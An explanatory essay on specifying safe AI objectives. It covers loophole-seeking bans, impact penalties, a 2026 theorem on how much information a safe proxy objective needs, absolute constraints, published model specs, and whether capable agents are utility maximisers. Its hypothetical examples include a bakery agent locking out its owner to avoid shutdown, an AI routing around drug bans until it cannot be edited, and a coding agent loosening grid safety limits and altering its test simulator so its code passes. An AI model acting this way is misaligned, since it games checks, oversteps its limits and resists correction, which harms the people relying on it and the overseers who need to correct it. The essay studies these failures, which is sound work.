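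Another approach is to keep the agent a maximiser but limit what its objective covers. The agent that scored only the first day's cakes, for example, had no reason to change the locks. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil as ways to make long-term investment in power and infrastructure less attractive.

A deadline also stops the recounting. If the objective is to have 100 cakes on the shelf at six o'clock, nothing the agent does at seven can change its score. Asking for the cakes "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, because the agent could deliver them and then keep checking that it had.

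With a one-day horizon, the owner has to do all the planning, from ordering tomorrow's flour to looking after the ovens. The agent may also do lasting damage in a day, since making thimble-sized cakes or skipping the safety checks takes no longer than ordinary baking.

If the owner sets a quota of 100 cakes a day for ten days, the agent will look after its flour and ovens. But the ten-day agent that changed the locks never baked more than 100 cakes a day, so the quota doesn't change its calculation and it still shuts the owner out.

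Limits on scope restrict the actions the agent can consider. A chess program that compares only legal moves can search for the best one as hard as its hardware allows, and it will never bribe its opponent, because bribery isn't among its options. It doesn't need good values or a modest goal to avoid bribery, but the same restriction prevents it from doing anything except play chess.

The bakery owner could let the agent choose only oven temperatures and baking times. This would stop it from buying flour or taking over other bakeries, but also from running the shop. If it could also choose the size of the cakes, it would make them tiny. If it could write to suppliers, it could order anything from one sack of flour to all the flour in town.

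## Why it is hard to list every forbidden behaviour

The bakery owner could let the agent run the whole shop and forbid the plans that cause trouble. Suppose the agent again counts cakes without a cap, and the owner forbids it to take control of every bakery in the country. The agent then switches to the plan with the next-highest expected count, which is to make thimble-sized cakes (9,900). If the owner forbids that too, the agent buys the town's flour on credit, and if the owner forbids that, it bakes overnight without safety checks. The agent bakes ordinary cakes with spare ovens only after the owner adds a fourth ban.

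### The nearest unblocked strategy

Four bans are enough only because the table has just six plans. An agent that could think of variations would barely have to change its plan. If the country has 10,000 bakeries of equal size and the agent is banned from taking control of all of them, it can try for 9,999. That attempt would produce an expected 19,998 cakes, only two fewer than without the ban.

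A minimum weight for cakes has much the same weakness. Suppose an ordinary cake weighs 500 grams and a thimble-sized one weighs 5, so the batter for 100 ordinary cakes makes 10,000 tiny ones. If the owner sets a minimum of 250 grams, the agent bakes 200 cakes of exactly that weight from the same batter. If the owner raises the minimum to 500 grams, the agent bakes cakes of exactly 500 grams and starts replacing butter with water.

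Yudkowsky calls the replacement plan the "nearest unblocked strategy". Banning an option does not remove the reason it scored well. The takeover scored well because a lot of ovens can make a lot of cakes, which is still true of all the ovens but one. The second-best plan is therefore often very similar to the best one, and may be as harmful. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes that a behaviour people want to ban probably scored highly to begin with.

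Penalising the agent for the plan instead of banning it works only if the penalty is large enough. If the owner deducts 100 cakes for attempting the takeover, the attempt is still worth 19,900. The agent prefers thimble-sized cakes only if the deduction exceeds 10,100.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* tells a story about programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After an upgrade, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for giving people heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the legal schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then considers paying humans to do it, then considers an advertising campaign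 to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. When the programmers penalise persuasion as well, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later, once it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

In symbols, an agent with utility function $U_i$ settles on a bad plan $X_i$, and the programmers replace the function with $U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$, where $P_i$ is a penalty on $X_i$. The agent then behaves well until its options expand and it settles on $X_{i+1}$, which resembles $X_i$ but narrowly avoids the penalty. The good behaviour in between is misleading, like the weak bakery agent's year of good service, because it shows only that the bans cover the plans the agent knows about so far.

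*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for the problem to recur. First, the agent has to be searching for any plan that achieves its goal, so that a plan similar to the banned one can work for the same reason. Second, the setting has to be too complicated for anyone to describe all the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square has no loopholes because a person can check the other eight. Third, the designers have to lack an exact definition of success. Chess is complicated, but a program with an exact definition of checkmate doesn't need an endless series of patches. People and companies meet these conditions fairly often, and when a government outlaws a profitable practice, they tend to adopt one that barely complies with the wording of the law.

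Paul, a commenter on the Arbital article, agrees with nearly all of this but doubts that it will matter. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He sees the problem as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. The reply is that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, even if their designers set out to build something else.

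### Ten to the thirty-ninth plans

An agent that makes one of 20 choices at each of 30 steps has $20^{30}$ possible plans, or about $10^{39}$. Checking them all at a billion plans a second would take more than two trillion times the age of the universe.

The number of possible plans makes the problem look harder than it is, because a single rule can exclude many plans at once. Suppose one of the 20 choices at every step is to borrow money. A rule against borrowing excludes every plan that includes borrowing at any step, which is about 79% of all plans. Banning a second choice as well raises the total to 96%. Similarly, the chess rule against moving into check takes one sentence to state but applies to more positions than anyone could list.

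The banned categories need to cover harmful plans that nobody foresaw. Excluding 96% of plans doesn't help if the highest-scoring harmful plan is among the other 4%, since a maximiser will choose it. The chess rule has no gaps because every position consists of the same pieces on the same 64 squares. Borrowing is harder to define, so the bakery agent could get around a ban on it by taking deposits for cakes it promises to bake next year, or by paying its suppliers in vouchers.

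Broader categories leave fewer gaps but are harder to define. A single ban on causing harm would be enough if the agent had a complete definition of harm. Arbital compares harm to "poisonous", a word that is simple to use but covers a set of molecules with an extremely complicated boundary. Examples labelled by people are unlikely to determine every part of such a boundary.

Banning whatever a language model judges to be harmful would rule out far more than any written list could, but a maximiser would have $10^{39}$ plans to search for one that the model wrongly judges harmless.

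### Forbidding all side effects

The owner could try a catch-all rule: make cakes, and otherwise leave the world as it is. Researchers turn this into a number called an impact penalty. The agent predicts the state of the world after each plan, measures how much it differs from a baseline state, and subtracts a multiple of the difference:

$$\text{score} = \text{expected cakes} - \lambda \, d(s, s_{\text{base}})$$

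Here $d$ measures how many things differ between the predicted state $s$ and the baseline $s_{\text{base}}$, and $\lambda$ is the number of cakes deducted from the score for each difference. For illustration, suppose ordinary baking changes ten things in the town and buying up the flour changes 5,000. With $\lambda$ at 1, ordinary baking scores 89 and the flour purchase scores −500. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.88, buying the flour scores higher than ordinary baking, and if it is above 9.9, the agent does best by not baking at all. The penalty also doesn't stop the agent from baking thimble-sized cakes, because they change about as much in the town as ordinary ones.

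The choice of baseline causes a stranger problem. If the baseline is the town as it was on the agent's first day, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a neighbour building a shed. Designers can avoid this by using the town as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. But suppose a fire breaks out in the shop and the agent puts it out so that it can carry on baking. Without the agent, the fire would have spread and burned down the house next door. The surviving house now counts as a difference from the baseline, so once the agent has finished baking, it can improve its score by burning the house down.

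Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, because the house is then still standing in the baseline too. It also weakens the agent's reason to clean up after itself. If the agent leaves an oven on, a minute later the baseline already includes the fire that will follow, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to go back and switch the oven off.

### How much information a safe objective needs

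In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy accept that a designer can usually patch a failure once someone has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They therefore calculate how much information about human preferences a designer would have to give an agent before it could safely maximise its objective.

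Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward function, $r^*$, gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1, and an outcome can be an entire history of the agent's observations. The designer fixes a proxy reward function, $\hat{r}$, for the agent before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions are consequentialist, meaning they score only outcomes.

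Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. One is knowing nothing about either the environment or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. They call the best expected result that an ignorant policy can achieve the "contemporary value", $V_0$, and think of it as the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI.

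Alternatively, an agent might understand the environment perfectly but maximise a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to suit it, perhaps beyond recognition. The best expected result from an unrelated objective is the "primordial value", $\bar{V}$. In the cases that concern Marklund and colleagues, it is close to zero and far below $V_0$. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar{V}$ and $V_0$. An agent that deliberately minimises $r^*$, for example, could do much worse.

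Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. It scores very well while creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

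The main theorem gives the minimum information an objective must contain if the agent's expected performance is to reach the safety threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is attainability, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over all the environments that might turn out to be the real one. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest. $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the unrelated objective. The last factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two biased coins are. If the coins land heads with probabilities $p$ and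 $q$, it equals

$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Take a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline, $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$, of 0.001. (Both numbers are illustrations.) The divergence is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 4 bits, and the total depends on attainability:

| Attainability | Minimum information | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4,000 bits | 500 bytes |
| One in a million | 4 million bits | half a megabyte |
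| One in a billion | 4 billion bits | half a gigabyte |

Low attainability makes the requirement larger because the designer has to prepare for many possibilities. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be possible. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy scores highest. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy must score a safe outcome highest in most groups. At about four bits per group, that requires about four million bits.

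Developers train large language models on trillions of words, which take up thousands of times as much space as half a gigabyte. But most of that text reveals little about what the designer wants, and only information that does counts towards the minimum. Human feedback is more relevant, but a choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so half a gigabyte, or four billion bits, would require at least four billion choices.

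Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The formula gives terabytes per outcome only if the baseline is extremely small. Lowering the baseline from 0.001 to one in a trillion raises the divergence only from 4 bits to 19, and reaching one terabyte would require a baseline with nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. Such a baseline is possible because nearly every conceivable sequence of log entries is meaningless noise, but a designer could exclude most of that noise with one rule.

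### Are outcomes really independent?

The theorem excludes such a rule because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, which isn't true of anyone's preferences. Under this assumption, an agent that learned that 100 cakes and a healthy town was a good outcome would have no idea whether 101 cakes and a healthy town was good too. The designer would therefore have to supply information about each outcome separately.

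A further assumption is that the designer's preferences don't depend on which outcomes are possible. This is also doubtful, because people developed their preferences in the actual world and mostly want things that somebody could get.

Marklund and colleagues recognise that assuming independent rewards is a limitation, and prove a second theorem that allows an extreme form of generalisation. They divide the outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the chance that a capable agent could reach some outcome in a given cell. If reaching any outcome in a cell is much easier than reaching one exact outcome, the designer needs far less information.

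They argue that reaching a cell probably isn't much easier than reaching a single outcome in it, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the environment is fully predictable and the outcomes in a cell are either all possible or all impossible, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching any one of its outcomes, and the minimum doesn't change.

This is plausible for small cells but not for broad ones. The cell "between 80 and 120 cakes, and nobody hurt" contains a vast number of exact histories. Any one of them is very unlikely to be attainable, but a capable agent could bring about at least one of them in almost any town. If the cell's attainability is 0.5, the minimum drops from four million bits to eight. So the theorem's strength depends on whether human preferences divide outcomes into a few broad cells or billions of small ones. That is nearly the same question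 as whether a few banned categories can cover the cases nobody foresaw. A small minimum wouldn't make an objective safe, because the theorem doesn't show that meeting the minimum is enough.

### A little optimisation

All this concerns an agent capable enough to find the very best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result about weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their weaker agent starts from $P_0$, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and pays a price for moving away from it. It chooses the mixture $P$ that maximises

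$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_P[\hat{r}] - d_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. Suppose $P_0$ contains just two policies, and the first has an expected proxy reward one point higher than the second. The agent follows the first policy 52.5% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 99.995% of the time when $\lambda$ is 10.

Under the law, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ will produce better results than $V_0$, however few bits the designer can supply. The only condition is that the policies in the starting mixture are not all equally good. To prove it, Marklund and colleagues take a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward plus unrelated noise, and show that true performance at first rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero. In the invented town, the first few units of cakes likewise raised welfare. The law doesn't specify where the improvement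 stops, and the gain may be tiny.

Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways. They often keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. (A quantilizer also stays close to what a person might do, but by a different rule.) These limits make a system less useful as well as less dangerous, so Marklund and colleagues, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, also suggest that the designer keep revising the proxy while the agent works. The designer could correct behaviour as it happens, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. How much this would help is an open question, because their theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance. The theorems also don't settle what happens with a system that stops learning before deployment and may or may not still be pursuing an objective.

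### Forbidding actions

The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for training AI systems never to perform certain acts, whatever those acts would achieve. Such an agent ranks its options by how seriously each would violate its duties, and considers expected value only to break ties. It would therefore not kill someone to make any number of cakes, whereas a large enough payoff can outweigh any fixed penalty.

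Barrington's main argument for absolute bans is that they help even when nobody knows exactly what an AI's goals are. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people. It might have found a case in which this is right, but its goals are much more likely to be wrong. A ban on mass killing therefore improves the expected outcome, and designers can impose it without a full account of human values.

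Absolute bans could also help with the shutdown button. An agent with a duty to leave the button alone can prefer that nobody presses it and still not interfere. Its designers don't have to make it exactly indifferent to being shut down, which Barrington considers nearly impossible.

Risk is harder to deal with, because almost everything an agent does carries some small chance of killing someone. Banning any such risk would stop it from driving to the supermarket, but a ban that applied only when a death was certain would let it take enormous risks. Barrington proposes that the agent calculate the expected violation and round it to the nearest multiple of some number.

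Suppose the bakery agent rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.01. Overnight baking fails 5% of the time, and if one failure in five causes a fire that kills one person, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so overnight baking is forbidden. Ordinary baking has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, which rounds to zero, so it is allowed. The rounding creates a loophole, because a nightly plan with 0.004 expected deaths also rounds to zero but adds up to one expected death over 250 nights. To close it, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk.

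Barrington concedes that an agent will be motivated to find loopholes in its duties. For example, a ban on killing could lead it to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Under an absolute ban, no gain is large enough to make the banned act worthwhile, but the agent still has a reason to look for the nearest act the ban doesn't cover. Such bans work best when anyone can recognise a violation from the act itself. "Never sign a loan agreement" is much easier to check than "never leave the owner worse off", although the agent could still ask a solicitor to sign.

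### Listing what is allowed

The owner could instead forbid everything except a list of approved actions. *Nearest unblocked strategy* ends by recommending something like this, with the AI choosing among strategies that people have actively approved. Mistakes in the list then tend to do less harm, because the shop just makes fewer cakes if the owner forgets to approve a useful plan, whereas the agent may carry out a harmful plan that the owner forgot to ban.

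This makes the agent less useful, as limits on its scope do. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer, where a designer would like to reward the result without knowing how to achieve it.

Steps that are acceptable individually can also combine into a plan that isn't. If the owner allows only five choices at each of the 30 steps, the agent still has about $10^{21}$ possible plans, and nobody can check them all either. For example, a limit of one sack of flour per order wouldn't stop the agent from buying all the flour in town through repeated orders.

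### Judgement and a few firm rules

AI companies now publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. These documents mostly describe what the model should care about and how it should weigh one thing against another, with firm rules for a few cases.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, fairly describes the advantages of rules. People can see in advance what a rule requires, they can tell more easily when a model breaks it, and it is harder to talk the model into bad behaviour. But people writing rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following the rules rigidly can then defeat their purpose. The constitution therefore relies mainly on good values and judgement. It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may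 not be reliable enough, or where people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that had no fixed commitments. One of its "hard constraints" is that Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. Claude is supposed to follow the hard constraints even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

Another reason to have few rules is how models learn. Askell and Carlsmith report that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. Suppose Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this didn't help the person. Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations too. If so, a long list of prohibitions could do harm even if each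 one is sensible.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

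The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also has a short list of "red-line principles" that put human safety and human rights first. Some of these apply to the company as well as its models. For instance, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions in its own products to make a model less objective.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and found that the red lines had stayed the same. In his view, OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action where Anthropic emphasises character, and the gap between the two has, if anything, widened. Several changes deal with loopholes. The new version discusses at length how a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. It also prohibits models from getting round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, which would rule out both having a solicitor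 sign the loan and having a separate machine administer heroin.

Under another rule, a model should treat side effects as real even when its task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Mowshowitz reports, with some regret, that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, though users of the earlier version may have been able to do much the same in practice. The rule is written in ordinary language, so it needs no baseline or value of $\lambda$, but it needs a model that can identify which side effects people would mind.

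Documents such as Claude's constitution depend heavily on what the model already understands. The constitution has roughly 155,000 characters, or about 1.2 million bits at eight bits per character. That is less than the four million bits in the example with an attainability of one in a million. The constitution can be this short because it uses words such as "honest" and "harmful", whose meaning the model has already learned.

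Training may still fail to give a model the values that a document describes, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude doesn't always live up to the values in their document. Partly for this reason, they ask Claude, for now, not to undermine human oversight even when its own ethical views favour doing so, so that people can find and correct mistakes. In the heroin story, the programmers could keep patching the AI's goal only until the AI became too capable for them to edit. Arbital grants that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and let the programmers change its goals, but advises against relying on this.

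## Whether capable AI systems are utility maximisers

Missing terms, caps and bans cause trouble because the agent keeps looking for whatever scores highest. If capable AI systems don't do this, much of the trouble may never arise. The best-known argument that they will starts from a theorem that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as a utility maximiser would. An agent that breaks one of the conditions may spend money and gain nothing. According to the argument, capable agents will avoid such losses, so we should expect them to choose like maximisers.

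### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes cake at least as much as a bun, and a bun at least as much as pie, it likes cake at least as much as pie.
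- **Continuity:** if it prefers cake to a bun and a bun to pie, it will give up the bun for a gamble between cake and pie when cake is likely enough, and keep the bun when pie is likely enough.
- **Independence:** if it prefers cake to a bun, it also prefers a coin toss for cake or pie to a coin toss for a bun or pie. The same holds for any other odds and any other third prize.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These numbers are the agent's utilities, and the agent's preferences fix only the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

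In the ice cream example, an observer who knows only the agent's preferences can work out its utilities. The observer assigns a utility of 0 to having no ice cream and 1 to chocolate. By continuity, the agent likes some chance of chocolate exactly as much as vanilla for certain. That chance is 62.5%, so vanilla gets a utility of 0.625. By independence, the observer can replace vanilla with this gamble in any lottery. A 50% chance of vanilla is as good as a 31.25% chance of chocolate, so the agent will prefer it to a 30% chance of chocolate. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces to a chance of chocolate in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

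### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers cake to a bun, a bun to pie, and pie to cake. No utilities fit these preferences, because cake would need a higher number than itself. If the agent has a cake and will pay one coin for any swap it prefers, a trader can offer it pie for the cake, then a bun for the pie, then a cake for the bun. The agent accepts each time and ends up with a cake again, three coins poorer. The trader can then start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

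An agent that breaks independence can lose money too. Suppose it prefers a cake to a bun, but prefers a ticket that gives it a bun if a coin lands heads to one that gives it a cake if the coin lands heads. Both tickets give nothing on tails. It starts with the cake ticket and pays $1 before the toss to exchange it for the bun ticket. If the coin lands heads, it pays another $1 to exchange the bun for a cake, so it has paid $2 for a cake that its first ticket would have given it anyway. If the coin lands tails, it has lost $1, because it would have got nothing with either ticket.

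Levine suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that behave like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would remove their own inconsistencies to avoid the same kind of loss.

Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that writers on AI safety have presented this argument as a mathematical result. They often refer to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else choose badly by its own standards. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cite proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict only what an agent believes, not what it prefers. The complete class theorem compares better and worse policies, but it assumes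 completeness and transitivity. Money pumps are supposed to fill the gap, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent trades.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness looks harmless, since an agent that has to choose will choose something. But there are two ways of having no preference between a pair of options. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the matter. If a dollar makes no difference, they have a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. (The agent that Thornley proposed for the shutdown problem has a gap of this kind between short lives and long ones.)

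Agents with gaps in their preferences also seem vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a whole cake to a cake with a slice missing, but has a gap between pie and either cake. It might swap the whole cake for pie and then the pie for the cake with a slice missing, losing a slice and gaining nothing.

Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, so after turning down the whole cake, it keeps the pie. Thornley proves that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can plan ahead.

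The policy would also stop the agent with circular preferences after one swap. But after giving up cake for pie, the agent would have to refuse a bun because it likes buns less than cake, even though it likes buns more than pie. This makes circular preferences harder to defend than gaps in preferences.

Completeness matters more than the other axioms because the arguments for them depend on it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published the most careful set of money pumps in 2022, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

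Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. He thinks the argument fails for continuity instead. Suppose an agent dreads pie so much that it will pay one coin to avoid a 10% chance of it, a 1% chance, or even a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, however extravagant this looks, because each payment removes a risk. Bales thinks a capable AI could well have such preferences, for example if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

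Bales notes that researchers who want a useful model can assume continuity for convenience, or use versions of the theory that do without it. But they can't use the money pump argument to claim that every capable agent must fit the model.

### Every behaviour fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a problem that would apply even if the money pump arguments were sound. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. We therefore can't infer that a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

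Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. An observer can score each possible history $h$ as follows:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot twitches at every step of } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that gives twitching the highest possible score. It won't acquire resources or resist being unplugged, unless its twitching happens to have that effect. Any other behaviour also maximises some utility function constructed in the same way.

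Even the victim of a money pump can be described as maximising utility. Bales describes an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Its choices make sense if it cares about when it has each thing. If it most wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, each swap can be worth paying for.

This is consistent with Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences isn't a maximiser. Thornley takes a list of outcomes as given and asks how the agent ranks them. Shah argues that an observer who can describe outcomes in as much detail as they like can always find a ranking that fits what the agent did.

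It is hard to fix this by allowing only sensible utility functions, because it is unclear which ones are sensible. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers several rules. Allowing only simple functions would exclude human values, which are complicated. Allowing only functions of the current world state would exclude them too, since people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. Allowing only functions that a person could understand might exclude an AI that had learned the values of an octopus.

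A more useful test is to change a system's surroundings and see what it still achieves. Levine describes a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. It kept the room warm only as long as the equipment stayed the same. If a system kept the room warm however people rewired it, we could predict what it would do after the next change from the description "it wants a warm room", but not from a list of its past actions. Levine reports a related theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of such changes, an observer who knows its utility function can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices.

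The theorem also allows for maximisers that would be fairly safe. Suppose the bakery agent's utility is the number of cakes in any history where it never borrows money or interferes with its owner, and −1 in every other history. It meets all four axioms, so no trader can money-pump it, but it will not buy the town's flour on credit or lock its owner out. Its utility function could also depend on only a small part of the world, such as whether today's orders go out on time. The risk of being money-pumped gives such an agent no reason to care about anything else.

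A commenter on *Foom and Doom 2* doubts that preferences about actions would last in a capable agent, and compares them to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may be happy for another person to pick the insects up, and might choose to get rid of the feeling if it became an obstacle. The commenter thinks our objection to murder is sturdier because many preferences about suffering and death support it. This may well be right, and it is a worry for anyone who hopes to rely on bans, but the four axioms don't settle which preferences last.

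### Would a capable agent avoid every loss?

The argument also depends on capable agents getting rid of all their exploitable preferences. Bales doubts that they will, partly because successful organisations haven't. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep voting despite fierce competition, presumably because traders rarely try to exploit them, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

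Someone can exploit an agent's circular preferences only if they know about them, want to take advantage and have the right goods to offer. People who want to take advantage of an agent usually have easier methods. Employers and governments use their greater power, and fraudsters lie, which could make even an agent that satisfied every axiom lose everything.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Instead of working to make an agent consistent, developers could teach it about finance, which might protect its money better. And an AI that trains its own successor may not want to correct the preferences it passes on. If it prefers pie to cake, a successor that would pay to swap pie for cake will seem wasteful to it, even if the successor's preferences are consistent.

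Bales draws a weaker conclusion, that the pressure to avoid losses will make AI systems behave more like maximisers, mostly in situations that come up often or where someone is likely to exploit them. That seems to be about as much as money-pump arguments can support. He adds that this conclusion is informative only if we also know something about the system's utility function, and in that case most of the useful information may come from knowing its goals.

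### Too many possibilities to compare

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real maximisers are physically impossible because the number of options grows too fast for any computer to score them all. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Language models avoid scoring every option by going straight to the next few plausible words, having learned what is plausible from human-written text.

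He concludes from this that AI systems won't converge on goals such as removing every obstacle. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would have to plan for an endless list of obstacles, such as hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and for the ways its precautions affect one another.

The arithmetic rules out an agent that always finds the best plan, and several of the theorems about power-seeking assume such an agent. It is much weaker evidence against an agent that looks for good plans and takes the best it finds. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. The ten-day bakery agent didn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice that its owner could close the shop. Bales similarly allows that the model can still be a good guide to systems that approximate maximisation, even though exact maximisation is infeasible when the agent describes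 the world in fine detail.

Levine sets out another model, from neuroscience, that was built for agents with limited computing power. Its agent has a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to have. An animal whose $g$ is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds the cold surprising, and acts to reduce the surprise. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity small:

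$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t)$$

The first sum is how surprising the agent's future observations $x_t$ will be on average, judged by its goal. The second is how much the agent expects to learn from those observations about the hidden state of the world, $z_t$. Without the second sum, the agent would be an ordinary maximiser with utility $\sum_t \log g(x_t)$. So this rival model is largely utility maximisation plus a preference for information, which substitutes for some of the planning that a limited agent can't do.

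### What training and competition select for

People who expect capable AI systems to resemble maximisers can grant most of these objections and still argue that the theorem describes where agents will end up, and that other forces take them there. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah in roughly this way. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A force towards such behaviour doesn't prove that it will arise, but may be enough to support the case for concern. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise accepts Shah's reasoning but argues that it overlooks an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

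Training is the clearest source of such a force. Suppose developers train a trading agent and score it by the coins it has at the end of the day. An agent that swaps cake for pie, pie for a bun and a bun for cake ends up three coins down, so training makes those swaps less likely. Training also removes twitching, which earns nothing, and keeps behaviour that brings in coins. As Levine points out, reinforcement learning, the main way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, so training has an objective from the start.

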